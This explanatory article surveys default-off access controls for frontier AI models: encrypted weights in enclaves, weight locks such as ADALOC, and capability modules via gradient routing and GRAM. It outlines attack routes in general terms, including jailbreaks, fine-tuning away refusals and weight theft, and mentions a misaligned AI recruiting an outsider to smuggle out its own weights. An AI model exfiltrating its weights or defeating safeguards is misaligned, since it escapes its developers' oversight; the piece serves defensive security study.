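# Access controls that keep frontier AI models switched off by default, and what they cost legitimate users

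## What it means for a model to be switched off by default

A default-off access control is a safeguard that keeps an AI model, or one of its capabilities, unusable until an authorised party unlocks it. Researchers and policy writers have proposed such controls for frontier models, the most capable systems of their day, because some of what these models can do is dual-use, meaning it has both harmless and harmful uses. For example, the knowledge behind a vaccine overlaps with the knowledge behind a biological weapon, and someone who can find vulnerabilities in a computer network can fix or exploit them. A company that offers such a capability to everybody will give it to a few customers who misuse it, but withholding it from everybody fails the vaccine researchers and network engineers. Default-off controls are meant to give these legitimate users access while keeping the capability from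 people who would misuse it. People disagree about whether this works and about how many honest users are still locked out.

### Weights, and access to them

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights, and nearly everything the model can do depends on them. This makes them unusually convenient to steal. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research organisation RAND, contrasts the weights, a single digital artifact that can be copied whole, with a laboratory's technical know-how, which is scattered across source code, documents and people's heads.

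Anyone who copies a model also needs machines to run it on. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that Llama 3.1 405B, a large model whose weights Meta lets people download, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips even at reduced numerical precision. The chips alone cost $200,000 or more. That price deters hobbyists, but a government could easily afford it, and smaller models run on a personal computer.

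Most people who use frontier models have only query access. They type into a chat window, or their software sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the provider's machines run the model and return the output. Weight access means having a copy of the model's weights, whether through release, licence or theft. The two differ in how much control the developer keeps. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, defines a closed model as one that people can reach only through the developer's own interface, so the developer can update, restrict or withdraw it and see who is using it for what. An open-weight model is a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and that nobody can recall.

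Some arrangements fall between query access and weight access. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) break access into which part of the model is offered, what people may do with it, and who is offered it. A provider may, for instance, let business customers fine-tune a model (train it further on a smaller set of data) while the weights stay on the provider's servers, so the customers can alter the model without having a copy of its weights.

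### Why the usual safeguards need the provider

Providers mostly rely on refusal training and filters to guard against misuse. In refusal training, they train the finished model on examples of harmful requests that it should decline. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests and the model's draft answers and block the ones that look harmful. Neither method removes the model's ability to produce harmful answers from its weights.

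Refusal training seems to make only a shallow change to how a model tends to respond. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, cites one finding that most of the effect comes from changes to the first few tokens (word fragments) of a reply, and others that a modest amount of fine-tuning removes the safeguards. Someone who steals the weights can do that fine-tuning in private. Filters are even easier to get around, because they run beside the model on the provider's machines and a thief can run the model without them.

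As long as the provider runs the model, both safeguards help somewhat, and when they fail, the provider can slow down or close a suspicious account. Sophisticated attackers still get past safeguards about half the time in tests if they have ten attempts, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio.

### Off until someone unlocks it

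*Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as one endpoint and one configuration. Every request goes to the same weights, with the same capabilities present, and safeguards around the weights are meant to detect misuse. If the model declines to discuss a software exploit with an anonymous user, it also declines to discuss it with a security engineer whom the provider has vetted. Providers can loosen the filters for the engineer or sell her a different model, but neither option changes the original model's weights.

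Under a default-off control, a model or capability does not work until the user has permission. The difference from the usual arrangement matters most for requests that no one can classify with confidence. The model would usually answer these because blocking depends on detection, but a default-off control leaves them unanswered until the person asking shows some entitlement, even if that person is honest.

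A model can be switched off by default for some requests but not others. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes a system that refuses "grey-zone" requests, whose harmfulness depends on who is asking and why, until the user passes a check of identity or credentials. But a classifier must still decide which outputs belong in the grey zone, so an attacker who fools the classifier avoids the check.

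The key that unlocks a model can be a cryptographic key, a set of weight values that the owner has held back, or a secret rearrangement of the weights. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a lock on a whole model. The owner looks for a small set *S* of the model's *d* weights to which its behaviour is especially sensitive, and changes them enough to make the model useless. The key is the list of pairs (*i*, *θᵢ*\*) for every *i* in *S*, where *i* is a position in the file and *θᵢ*\* is the original value at that position. Writing these values back restores the model. Without them, it is useless for all tasks, including harmless ones such as drafting a letter and harmful ones such as designing malware.

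Developers can switch off one capability by default and leave others, such as writing letters, available. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained small models that behave like ordinary language models in their public configuration. A secret key specifies how to rearrange about 5 per cent of the weights, which gives the model abilities that the public version lacks. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) provide terms for describing such schemes. They informally define a capability as the ability to perform a particular type of task, and they call the collection of capabilities that a given version of the model has its capability profile. A hospital and a bank could use the same model under different profiles. The idea follows the long-standing computer security rule of least privilege,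 which gives users only the permissions their task requires.

Switching off only specific capabilities by default seems like a better tradeoff than switching off the whole model. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which is about giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, argues that controls on cyber capabilities alone are less likely to interfere with the model's other uses, though some of these controls still need research. But somebody has to decide where a restricted capability begins and ends, which isn't necessary when the whole model is restricted. For example, anyone who restricts "virology" must decide whether the restriction also covers immunology.

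### One request, four places to refuse it

Suppose, to use Wybitul's example, that a vaccine researcher asks a hosted model which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone who wanted a virus to evade the immune system might ask exactly the same question. Before the researcher gets an answer, her request must pass four enforcement points, which are places where a mechanism checks permission and can refuse it.

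If the provider stores a model's weights in encrypted form, a machine without the key cannot load the model to answer any question. The provider can use this control to deny the file to a machine or a member of staff, but not to block an individual question from a researcher, because the check happens before she types it. Encrypted storage also does not protect a copy that someone has already decrypted.

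Some processors can keep data encrypted while they work on it and can produce an attestation, a signed proof of which software they are running. A provider can withhold the key unless this proof shows an approved machine running an unaltered, approved program. If that program includes the provider's filters, a thief cannot remove them and still get the key. But the processor does not assess the content of requests, so it handles the question about antibodies like any other input.

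A capability can also be switched off in the weights of a running model. If that capability is virology, a researcher who asks about it gets the sort of reply that a model with little training in virology would give, and so does every other user. To make access depend on the user, the provider has to add something outside the weights. In the scheme of Vanagas and colleagues, a gateway links each user to a profile, and a mechanism inside the model then applies it. They claim protection only against people with query access, because someone who can alter the weights can remove the restriction. El Feghali and colleagues aim for a restriction that holds even when anyone can download the weights.

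The last enforcement point is the provider's service. The storage and hardware checks happened when the server started, so the service is the first one the researcher's request reaches. Here the provider has her account, her history, any credentials she has supplied, the question and the draft answer. It can refuse the user, the request or the output, or pass her to a weaker model. This is the only point where the provider can consider who she is and what she says she wants the answer for. It is also the easiest point to avoid for anyone who has the weights, since their requests never pass through the service.

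### Who is trying to get in

An access control can work well against one kind of attacker and be useless against another, so calling it "secure" means little until someone specifies the attacker.

The outsider with query access has only an account. This attacker can try jailbreaks (wordings that get a model past its refusal training) or split a harmful question into several that each look harmless. Where the provider offers fine-tuning, the outsider can also submit training data meant to weaken the safeguards. Shah and colleagues add that an attacker with enough queries may recover approximate weights or details of the model's design, gaining part of what a thief would take.

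The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, ranks attackers by operational capacity and sets out five levels of security to match. According to a page of the same title by Irregular, a co-author's security company, the report identifies 38 distinct attack vectors and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. Someone who steals a model's weights can work on their copy for as long as they like. A person who lawfully downloads an open-weight model has the same technical powers, so any lock meant to survive release must hold against both.

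*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes chips that encrypt a model's weights during training, so that the model will not run outside authorised environments unless an oversight body grants a key. It acknowledges that this does not prevent misuse by insiders. They already work where the weights or keys are kept, and many people have such access because building a large model takes many teams.

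Verified users can also misuse their access. Once the provider has checked a person's identity or employer and granted access, the control no longer restricts them. The provider can then only monitor whether their requests fit the stated purpose, and people learn to evade monitoring. Shah and colleagues give the example of American bank customers who split up their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. Verified users can combine their access too, for example if one is approved for virology and another for cybersecurity.

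### Two ways to be wrong

An access control can fail by admitting users it should exclude or by blocking legitimate ones. When these errors occur in a model's answers, Wybitul calls them under-refusal and over-refusal, respectively. A false block is the refusal of a legitimate user or request at any enforcement point.

A provider can easily avoid either helping attackers or refusing legitimate users, but for a given amount of information, reducing one error usually increases the other. A model that refuses every request never helps a poisoner, as Shah and colleagues observe, but it doesn't help legitimate users either. If a provider scores each request for danger and blocks everything above a cut-off, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker who send the same sentence get the same score, so any cut-off that blocks the attacker also blocks the researcher. Checks on people work in much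 the same way. Requiring a government biosafety certificate will stop more impostors, but also capable scientists in countries that issue no such certificate.

Better information about users can ease the trade-off between safety and access. If a provider knows which of two senders works in a vaccine laboratory, it can answer that one and refuse the other. Wybitul argues that if a provider now refuses everybody, offering verification can only help legitimate users, since those who decline it are no worse off. Safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to deter nearly all attackers. If the provider now answers everybody, even a perfect check burdens legitimate users, because they have to go through it.

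The two errors also do different kinds of harm. Kembery and colleagues stress that a developer cannot take back weights once they have spread, so a single lax decision may create risks indefinitely. Overly tight access does harm more slowly, as useful applications go unbuilt, safety research arrives late, and fewer people make decisions about advanced AI. A provider can reverse a mistaken block if it hears about it, but many of the people it turns away will presumably give up.

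### Where the views divide

Those who worry most about theft want the whole model encrypted and tied to approved hardware, so that stolen weights do not run. Others would leave the general model available and lock only its dangerous capabilities, for instance by putting them in modules that the provider can remove. Supporters of verified access would grant access based on who the user is and what a verification programme has established about them. Critics think default-off access does more harm than good because it burdens honest users and gives power to whoever controls access.

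Much of the disagreement concerns four points. First, it is unclear whether a lock inside the weights can hold against someone who has those weights and can retrain them. Second, people dispute whether a developer can withhold one capability without damaging related ones, such as general biology when the locked subject is virology. Third, estimates differ on how much legitimate work the checks block, delay or exclude. Fourth, even people who want a lock disagree about who should be able to open it.

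## The view that stolen weights should not run

Some people who work on AI security want a frontier model to run only on machines its developer has approved, so that a stolen copy would be useless to whoever takes it. They assume that somebody will eventually copy the weights. Guards, passwords and careful hiring make this less likely, but they do nothing about a copy that has already got out.

### Why plan for a successful theft

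In a 2024 report for RAND, Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. They cited press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

Theft is attractive because models are expensive to train but cheap to run. The same researchers cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimate that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Apart from the weights, a thief needs only hardware and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The provider's filters and account bans don't affect the stolen copy, and the thief can remove its trained refusals with some fine-tuning.

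Theft is hard to prevent because weights can be stolen in many ways. Nevo and colleagues interviewed about thirty experts and sorted these ways into nine categories. Some are familiar, such as tricking an employee out of a password or attacking outdated software. Others involve planting a job candidate, bribing a member of staff or breaking in with guns. Some of the tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, so a company with flawless software can still lose its model through a bribed engineer or a forgotten backup.

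The RAND report's five security levels show how hard full prevention would be. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 most professional opportunists, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most operations by leading state-backed groups, and level 5 most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5. Some of their experts thought level 3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system would ever be much of a hurdle for a top intelligence agency.

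If the pessimists are right, a developer that attracts such an agency's attention should expect to have its model weights stolen. Even if they are wrong, the developer has to prevent every theft, because nobody can recall a leaked model.

The thief may also have help from the model. Shah and colleagues consider a misaligned AI system, one that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, recruiting a malicious outsider to help smuggle out its weights. To prevent theft, they propose, among other measures, limiting how many people can reach the weights on their own authority. Staff would normally work through software interfaces, which a security team can harden. *Frontier Model Security*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, similarly recommends that nobody have standing access to critical systems. An engineer who needs access would ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive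 it for a limited time.

Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others called so drastic a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Whatever the limit, a thief who gets past these controls has a working model, which is the best argument for also making the file unusable without something the thief does not have.

### How encrypted weights work

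Encrypting a stored file is routine, and Nevo and colleagues ask for it even at level 1. Protecting the weights while the model is in use is harder, because the computer has to multiply the actual weights by the actual inputs. Some methods can calculate with numbers that stay encrypted, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rules them out for now as too immature for the scale and speed that AI models need. Pattern Labs is a security company where one of the RAND report's co-authors worked. The weights therefore have to be readable somewhere, and the designer has to make that place as small and as closed as possible.

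The usual choice is a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a part of a machine whose memory nothing else can access, not even the operating system. The hardware enforces this and also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.

Write Enc(*a*, *b*) for *b* encrypted with the key *a*. In outline, the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe works as follows.

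1. The developer encrypts the weights *θ* with a data key *k*, giving Enc(*k*, *θ*), and then encrypts *k* with a master key *m*, giving Enc(*m*, *k*). A separate key service holds *m*. Both encrypted items can sit in ordinary cloud storage. The developer should then destroy the unencrypted weights, since a thief would otherwise go after those.

2. A server loads a small program into its enclave. The hardware computes fingerprints of this program and of the software that started the machine, and signs them. The signed document is the attestation. It also contains a new public key *p*. Anyone can encrypt a message with *p*, but only this enclave can decrypt it.

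3. The enclave sends the attestation and Enc(*m*, *k*) to the key service. The service checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the approved program. If they match, it recovers *k* and sends back Enc(*p*, *k*).

4. The enclave recovers *k*, decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and starts answering requests.

A thief who copies Enc(*k*, *θ*) from storage cannot read the weights without the key. *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, from the software company Red Hat, calls such a file "inert" until it reaches a machine that has passed the check. If the thief alters the approved program to write the weights to disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a server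 needs to decrypt the weights, which is about as close as this approach gets to a literal off switch.

An encryption key is easier to guard than the weights themselves, though there is some merit to the objection that a thief who can reach the weights can probably reach the key. A good key service never gives out the master key and performs only a few kinds of operation with it, while researchers want to fine-tune, test and copy the weights all the time. Encryption therefore lets defenders concentrate on protecting a small key that hardly anyone needs to handle, rather than a large set of weights that many people use.

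Security depends heavily on where the key service runs. A cloud company's key service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there can edit the access policy and give himself permission to decrypt the weights. The developer can run its own service instead, but must then build it securely. Levels 4 and 5 of RAND's scale require the key to be created inside an enclave and stay there, which is awkward to engineer because some enclaves have no permanent storage for a key.

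The approved program is another weak point. Attestation proves that a machine is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. An attacker who breaks into the computers the developer uses to build the program could add a few lines that leak the weights. If nobody notices, the developer will approve the fingerprint of the sabotaged version, and every later check will succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that several parties compile the same source code separately and check that the results are identical to the last bit.

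Protecting the weights is also harder because large models run mainly on accelerators such as Nvidia's H100, which are separate from a server's main processor. The H100 has its own enclave features, so the weights can stay encrypted until they are inside it. If an accelerator lacks those features, the weights travel to it from the processor unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this arrangement is "not airtight". They also treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the security of links between several accelerators out of scope. But Llama 3.1 405B, which is far from the largest model, needs eight H100s, so anyone who protects a frontier model this way has to secure those links too.

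The design covers only inference, the stage at which a finished model answers requests. During training and research, the weights normally exist in readable form. A developer could also train inside an enclave, so that even its own staff never had direct access to the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention this for models that need level 4 or 5 protection, but do not work out how to do it.

### What is in use and what is still a plan

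In mid-2024 the experts Nevo and colleagues consulted overwhelmingly agreed that this technology, known as confidential computing, was the right next step for protecting weights, but the researchers also described it as "nascent and not production-ready". The basic components are now on sale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer enclaves to cloud customers, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic say only that these products provide some of the guarantees their design needs.

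Google's Private AI Compute service, announced in November 2025, runs models such as Gemini inside enclaves on Google's own chips, according to *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, has a product called Model Vault Encrypted. In its *Security Model*, Cohere promises that a customer's prompts and responses stay hidden even from whoever operates the underlying machines.

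Both services mainly aim to protect users' privacy rather than model weights. The same enclave can protect both, but a company that hides its customers' prompts has not necessarily secured its model against theft. When Anthropic published its work with Pattern Labs, it gave weight security as one of two main reasons to adopt the technology. Anthropic said it was "researching and building" the technology, which does not mean that Claude already runs this way.

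Still, demand for privacy may fund security. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if the weights are readable only inside the enclave that protects users' queries, a thief has to defeat the same defences to get either. The post gives a probability of about 70 per cent that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch such services by mid-2027. This is one person's forecast, but the incentive seems real, because customers will pay for confidentiality, while few would pay extra to stop a foreign government from stealing their supplier's model.

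Access controls place very little burden on legitimate users of a hosted model, since the server obtains its key before any user logs in. Some designs add computing work. In one, the main processor decrypts the weights in its own enclave and encrypts them again before sending them to the accelerator.

Most of the burden falls on the developer's staff. Nevo and colleagues warn that level 4 requires considerably greater sacrifices of productivity and convenience than lower levels, and that level 5 puts security ahead of keeping the service running. Their experts argued most about the measures that would hurt collaboration and company culture.

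Encryption may give some users access they would otherwise lack. A hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company might want to run a model on its own machines, but a developer worried about theft would normally refuse to hand over the weights. With enclaves, the developer can send the hospital an encrypted model that the hospital can use but not read. Encryption does disadvantage people who need to inspect or change the weights, such as outside safety researchers.

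### Locks made from the weights themselves

Encryption does not protect a copy that someone has already decrypted. This matters particularly to companies that license their models, since readable copies can spread from one customer to the next. Another line of research therefore tries to build the access control into the network itself. Most of this work is meant to protect commercial property rather than prevent misuse, and the "key" it uses is usually not a cryptographic key.

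*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* describes several earlier designs. In some, the owner trains the network on inputs altered with a secret, so that it works only for people who can alter their inputs in the same way. Each new key then requires retraining the network. Another design adds a "passport layer", and the network is accurate only when the user supplies the right passport. Later designs modify the weights of a trained network. AdvParams makes carefully chosen harmful changes to some of them, NNSplitter divides the network into a public part and a small secret part, and CoreLocker disables its most influential channels. In all three, the key is a record of the original values.

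*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* proposes ADALOC, which is the same kind of lock but is meant to survive updates. The owner ranks the neurons in each layer by the sum of the absolute values of their incoming weights, |*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …, and puts the top 5 per cent into the key. The key is the list of positions and original values described in the previous section, κ = {(*i*, *θᵢ*\*) : *i* ∈ *S*}, where *S* is the set of chosen positions. To lock the model, the owner sets *θᵢ* = 0 for every *i* in *S* and leaves all other weights unchanged, and to unlock it, the owner restores *θᵢ* = *θᵢ*\*.

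For example, a toy model might turn a photograph into four numbers, multiply each by a weight and add up the results. A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "dog". Suppose the weights are (−0.1, −3, 2, −0.1). If a photograph of a cat gives the numbers (1, 0, 1, 0), the model labels it correctly because the total is −0.1 + 2 = 1.9. If a photograph of a dog gives (0, 1, 0, 1), the total is −3 − 0.1 = −3.1, so the model labels that correctly too.

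The owner locks the two largest weights. The key is {(2, −3), (3, 2)} and the locked model is (−0.1, 0, 0, −0.1). Both photographs now score −0.1, so the model labels everything a dog and does no better than a coin toss. Anyone with the key can put −3 and 2 back in the second and third positions, and the model works again.

### Why updates broke the earlier locks

Companies usually fine-tune a model for new customers and new data once it is in use, and ordinary fine-tuning can change any weight. Suppose the owner of the toy model fine-tunes it and the first weight moves from −0.1 to 1. If the owner then sets the second and third weights to zero as before, the result is (1, 0, 0, −0.1). This scores the cat at 1 and the dog at −0.1, which is correct in both cases. The model now works without the key because the useful learning has moved into weights that the lock does not cover.

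The owner can make a new lock after every update and send everyone the whole model again, but this is expensive if updates come weekly. ADALOC instead freezes every weight outside *S* and trains only the weights in the key. In the toy model, an update might change −3 and 2 to −3.4 and 2.6. Setting these to zero gives (−0.1, 0, 0, −0.1), the same locked file as before. The owner only has to send authorised users a new key, and a thief who already has the locked file gains nothing by stealing the new locked version.

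This is useful only if the model can learn a new task by changing so few weights, and choosing large weights seems to help. In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, an image classifier reached 81.97 per cent accuracy when every weight could change and 81.14 per cent when only the largest 5 per cent could. Accuracy was 51.90 per cent with a random 5 per cent and 28.42 per cent with the smallest 5 per cent.

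To compare the locks, ADALOC's designers made each key for ResNet-152, a large image classifier, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They then adapted the classifier to three other image sets and measured its accuracy without the key. The MNIST column shows that accuracy before any update.

| Accuracy without the key | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvParams | 10.62% | 87.19% | 91.80% | 87.01% |
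| NNSplitter | 10.00% | 90.29% | 93.40% | 86.20% |
| CoreLocker | 10.00% | 81.71% | 80.07% | 76.26% |
| ADALOC | 10.00% | 10.01% | 10.00% | 1.02% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1% |

Before any update, all four locks reduced the classifier to roughly random guessing without the key. After an update, the three older locks gave little protection. On CIFAR-100, the classifier was up to 87.01 per cent accurate without the key under those locks, compared with 1.02 per cent under ADALOC.

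The comparison is slightly unfair to the older locks, whose inventors assumed that the model would stay fixed. An owner who changed the model could presumably have locked it again. The comparison also comes from ADALOC's own designers, although several of them had also built CoreLocker and were therefore criticising their own earlier work.

The protection sometimes makes a model less accurate for authorised users. With the key, ADALOC's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 88.88 per cent, slightly better than the 87.35 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10 it was about three points worse. The largest loss, about eight points, would matter to a paying customer. It came when a small language model called DeBERTa was tested on classifying the sentiment of tweets, where it reached 74.50 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning and 66.20 per cent when only the key could change.

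There is also a mathematical argument that a locked model must be useless, but it is weaker than the test results. If the owner removes a fraction *α* of the weights in each of *L* layers, starting with the largest, the main term in an upper limit on how much the model's outputs can vary falls to at most (1 − *α*)*ᴸ* of its original value. A small limit is good for the owner because a model whose outputs never vary gives the same answer to everything. But with *α* = 0.05 and 12 layers, the factor is 0.95¹², or about 0.54, which still allows enough variation for a working model. The proof also assumes a simpler kind of network than those tested. In practice, the largest weights evidently matter much more than the formula guarantees.

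All these tests used image classifiers and small language models that sort text into categories. None used a model that writes text, let alone a frontier model. ADALOC's designers suspect that abilities are more spread out in such models, which may make the key less stable. It would also be harder to tell whether the lock had worked. A classifier that guesses at random is plainly useless, but a damaged chatbot might still produce a few correct steps of a dangerous procedure among the nonsense.

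### Which copy each method protects

If a thief copies a model from storage, encryption protects it better than a weight lock does, because the encrypted file reveals nothing about the weights without the key. A model locked with ADALOC still contains most of its trained weights, and the zeros show exactly which ones are missing. ADALOC is designed to hide only the values of the missing weights, not their positions. This gives the thief a head start on retraining the model, though whether retraining can fill the gaps is disputed.

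While an encrypted model is running, it has to be readable inside the enclave, so a thief who gets into the enclave takes the whole model. With a weight lock, only the missing values have to be in protected memory. The rest of the model can stay in ordinary memory, and a thief who copies that gets the locked version.

This helps on small devices, where an enclave may have only about 10 megabytes to spare, but it would help less with a frontier model. Five per cent of the weights in Llama 3.1 405B is about 20 billion numbers, or 40 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the owner would still need a large and well-protected enclave.

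A weight lock also does not protect a copy that has already been unlocked. A customer who receives the key and uses it to restore the weights on an ordinary computer has a normal model that they can copy and sell. The ADALOC paper therefore proposes that enclaves store and release the key, and presents the lock as an addition to secure hardware. This is sensible, but the owner of a locked model still has to trust the same kind of hardware as the owner of an encrypted one.

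## The view that only dangerous capabilities should be locked

A lock on a whole model withholds its harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Roland and colleagues criticize the access tiers AI companies already use for a similar reason. A tier applies to a whole account and a whole model, so a user gets either everything the model can do or a weaker model for every task. They would rather give a vetted biosecurity laboratory access to a model with advanced virology capabilities and give everyone else the same model without them.

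Developers can already keep a model from learning a subject by removing texts about it before training, which is called data filtering. A jailbreak cannot bring out knowledge that the model never acquired, and Roland and colleagues treat filtering as the gold standard for removing a capability. But each training run produces one model with a fixed set of capabilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that a developer who wants one version with advanced virology and one without has to train two models. At Gemini Ultra's estimated training cost, training five versions would cost nearly $1 billion.

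A developer could save money by training one model on filtered data, copying it and fine-tuning each copy on one restricted subject. But it would then have to keep every copy running, including one that only a few virologists use. El Feghali and colleagues add that servers work most efficiently when many requests share the same weights, and requests to separate copies can't. If a single training run could produce one model whose knowledge of each subject could be removed, a provider could afford to serve the virologists without giving everyone else access to that virology knowledge.

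### Confining a subject to one part of the network

During training, a language model predicts the next token of a text. Its loss is a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, and the training program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower it. Nothing in this process keeps knowledge of virology in one place, so it ends up spread through the network.

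Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed controlling which parts of the network learn from which texts. Call the signal at a point *v* in the network the amount by which the loss would change if the output of *v* changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it from the signals at the later points *u* that *v* feeds into. Gradient routing adds a multiplier *α* to each connection:

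signal(*v*) = Σ *α*(*v*, *u*) × signal(*u*) × ∂*u*/∂*v*

If every *α* is 1, this is ordinary training. If the developer sets some of them to 0 for virology texts, the weights behind those connections receive no training signal from the texts and do not learn from them. The whole network still contributes to the prediction, but only the chosen region learns from the result, and the developer can delete that region after training.

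In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on texts relevant to biological weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the model needed a short repair on web text. After the repair and a little retraining on two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on web text.

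The difference hardly changed when the researchers left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the deleted neurons had evidently learned more about virology than those words. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. They saw it again when they tied one internal dimension of a model to the word "California" and found that "Oregon" and "Sacramento" had become associated with it too. Their explanation is that once a region of the network contains useful features for a subject, those features also improve predictions on related, unlabelled texts. The loss on these texts is then already low, so training does little to make the rest of the network learn the same features.

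Absorption would be very useful, because nobody can label training data perfectly. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were relevant. Filtering with it discarded more than 8 per cent of the training data.

Shilov and colleagues developed a variant called selective gradient masking, which reserves some of the network's weights for the subject to be removed. Texts labelled as belonging to that subject change only the reserved weights. For texts labelled as harmless, the training program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Texts whose classification is uncertain can change all the weights. The method blocks changes to the weights directly, whereas the 2024 version blocked the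 training signal as it passed back through the network, which disturbed other learning and let more of the subject leak into the general weights.

One test removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. For any given level of general knowledge, the model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, whether the filter removed only biology or also medicine, chemistry and environmental science, but it learned general knowledge 6 per cent more slowly. In a smaller experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, leakage of the targeted knowledge into the general weights fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

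These experiments aimed to remove a subject from the model permanently. But Cloud and colleagues had already suggested that a developer could keep such a region of the model and limit who may use it.

### How GRAM works

In July 2026, researchers at the company AE Studio, working with Anthropic, published gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that does this for several subjects at once.

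Current language models are transformers, which consist of many similar layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons known as an MLP, which processes the result. Roland and colleagues keep a large MLP in every layer, the core, and put several small ones beside it. These are the auxiliary modules, one for each restricted subject. The output of this part of the layer is

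*h*_out = *m*₁*E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*_N*E*_N(*h*_in)

Here *h*_in is the list of input numbers, *E*₁ is the core, and *E*₂ to *E*_N are the modules. Each *m* is a switch set to 0 or 1, and *m*₁ is always 1 because the core is always on. If *E*₂ is the virology module and the only module switched on, the output is *E*₁(*h*_in) + *E*₂(*h*_in).

Many language models divide their layers into blocks called experts and use a trained router to decide which experts handle each token. GRAM instead uses the label on the data to determine which modules are on during training, and the provider decides afterwards.

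The training program works through the data in batches, each with a single label. In the main experiment, it treats the batches as follows.

| Batch | What is switched on | What the batch updates |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Everything that is switched on |
| Virology text | The core and the virology module | The virology module always, the core weights in half the batches |

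The other restricted subjects are handled the same way as virology. "Core weights" here means all the weights outside the modules, including the attention weights. When a module is off, it doesn't affect the prediction, and its weights aren't updated from it.

Anthropic's short description, in which the general weights are frozen while the model trains on virology, is a simplification, because half of the virology batches also update those weights. This is a compromise. In trials on children's stories, always freezing the general weights gave the cleanest removal but made the model worse at general text and at the restricted topics it was allowed to keep. Never freezing them had the opposite effect, leaving more of each restricted topic behind when its module was removed.

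Training switches on a random module for only some batches of general text. If modules never took part in predicting this text, switching one on later would disturb the core, and if one were always on, the core would come to depend on it and perform badly alone. Roland and colleagues recommend switching one on in 20 to 50 per cent of these batches.

### Why four modules give sixteen profiles

The provider removes virology from the finished model by setting the virology switch to 0 in every layer or by deleting the module from the file. The remaining switches define the model's capability profile.

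Four modules that can each be switched on or off give 2⁴ = 16 possible profiles, from everything off to everything on. One training run produces all 16, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each. A fifth module would double the number of profiles to 32, still from one run.

This only helps if the modules work together. Roland and colleagues found that the model was as good at virology with all four modules on as with just its virology module on, even though training had never switched on all four at once.

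The main rival method, LoRA adapters, did worse here. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer fine-tunes onto a finished model. In this case the model had been trained on filtered data, and each adapter added back one subject. When the researchers switched on all four adapters together, the model got worse at everything. They have no clear explanation for the difference.

A provider can also switch a module partly on. If the provider multiplies the module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the model's ability in that subject rises smoothly with the number, while its general ability stays the same. A provider could in principle give a student partial access to the model's knowledge of virology and a research institute full access, though nobody has worked out what partial access would let the student do.

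### Measuring what a model has missed

Losses are hard to compare between subjects and between models, because a reduction that takes little computing early in training can take an enormous amount near the end. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio, which relates the loss to the amount of training an ordinary model would have needed to reach it.

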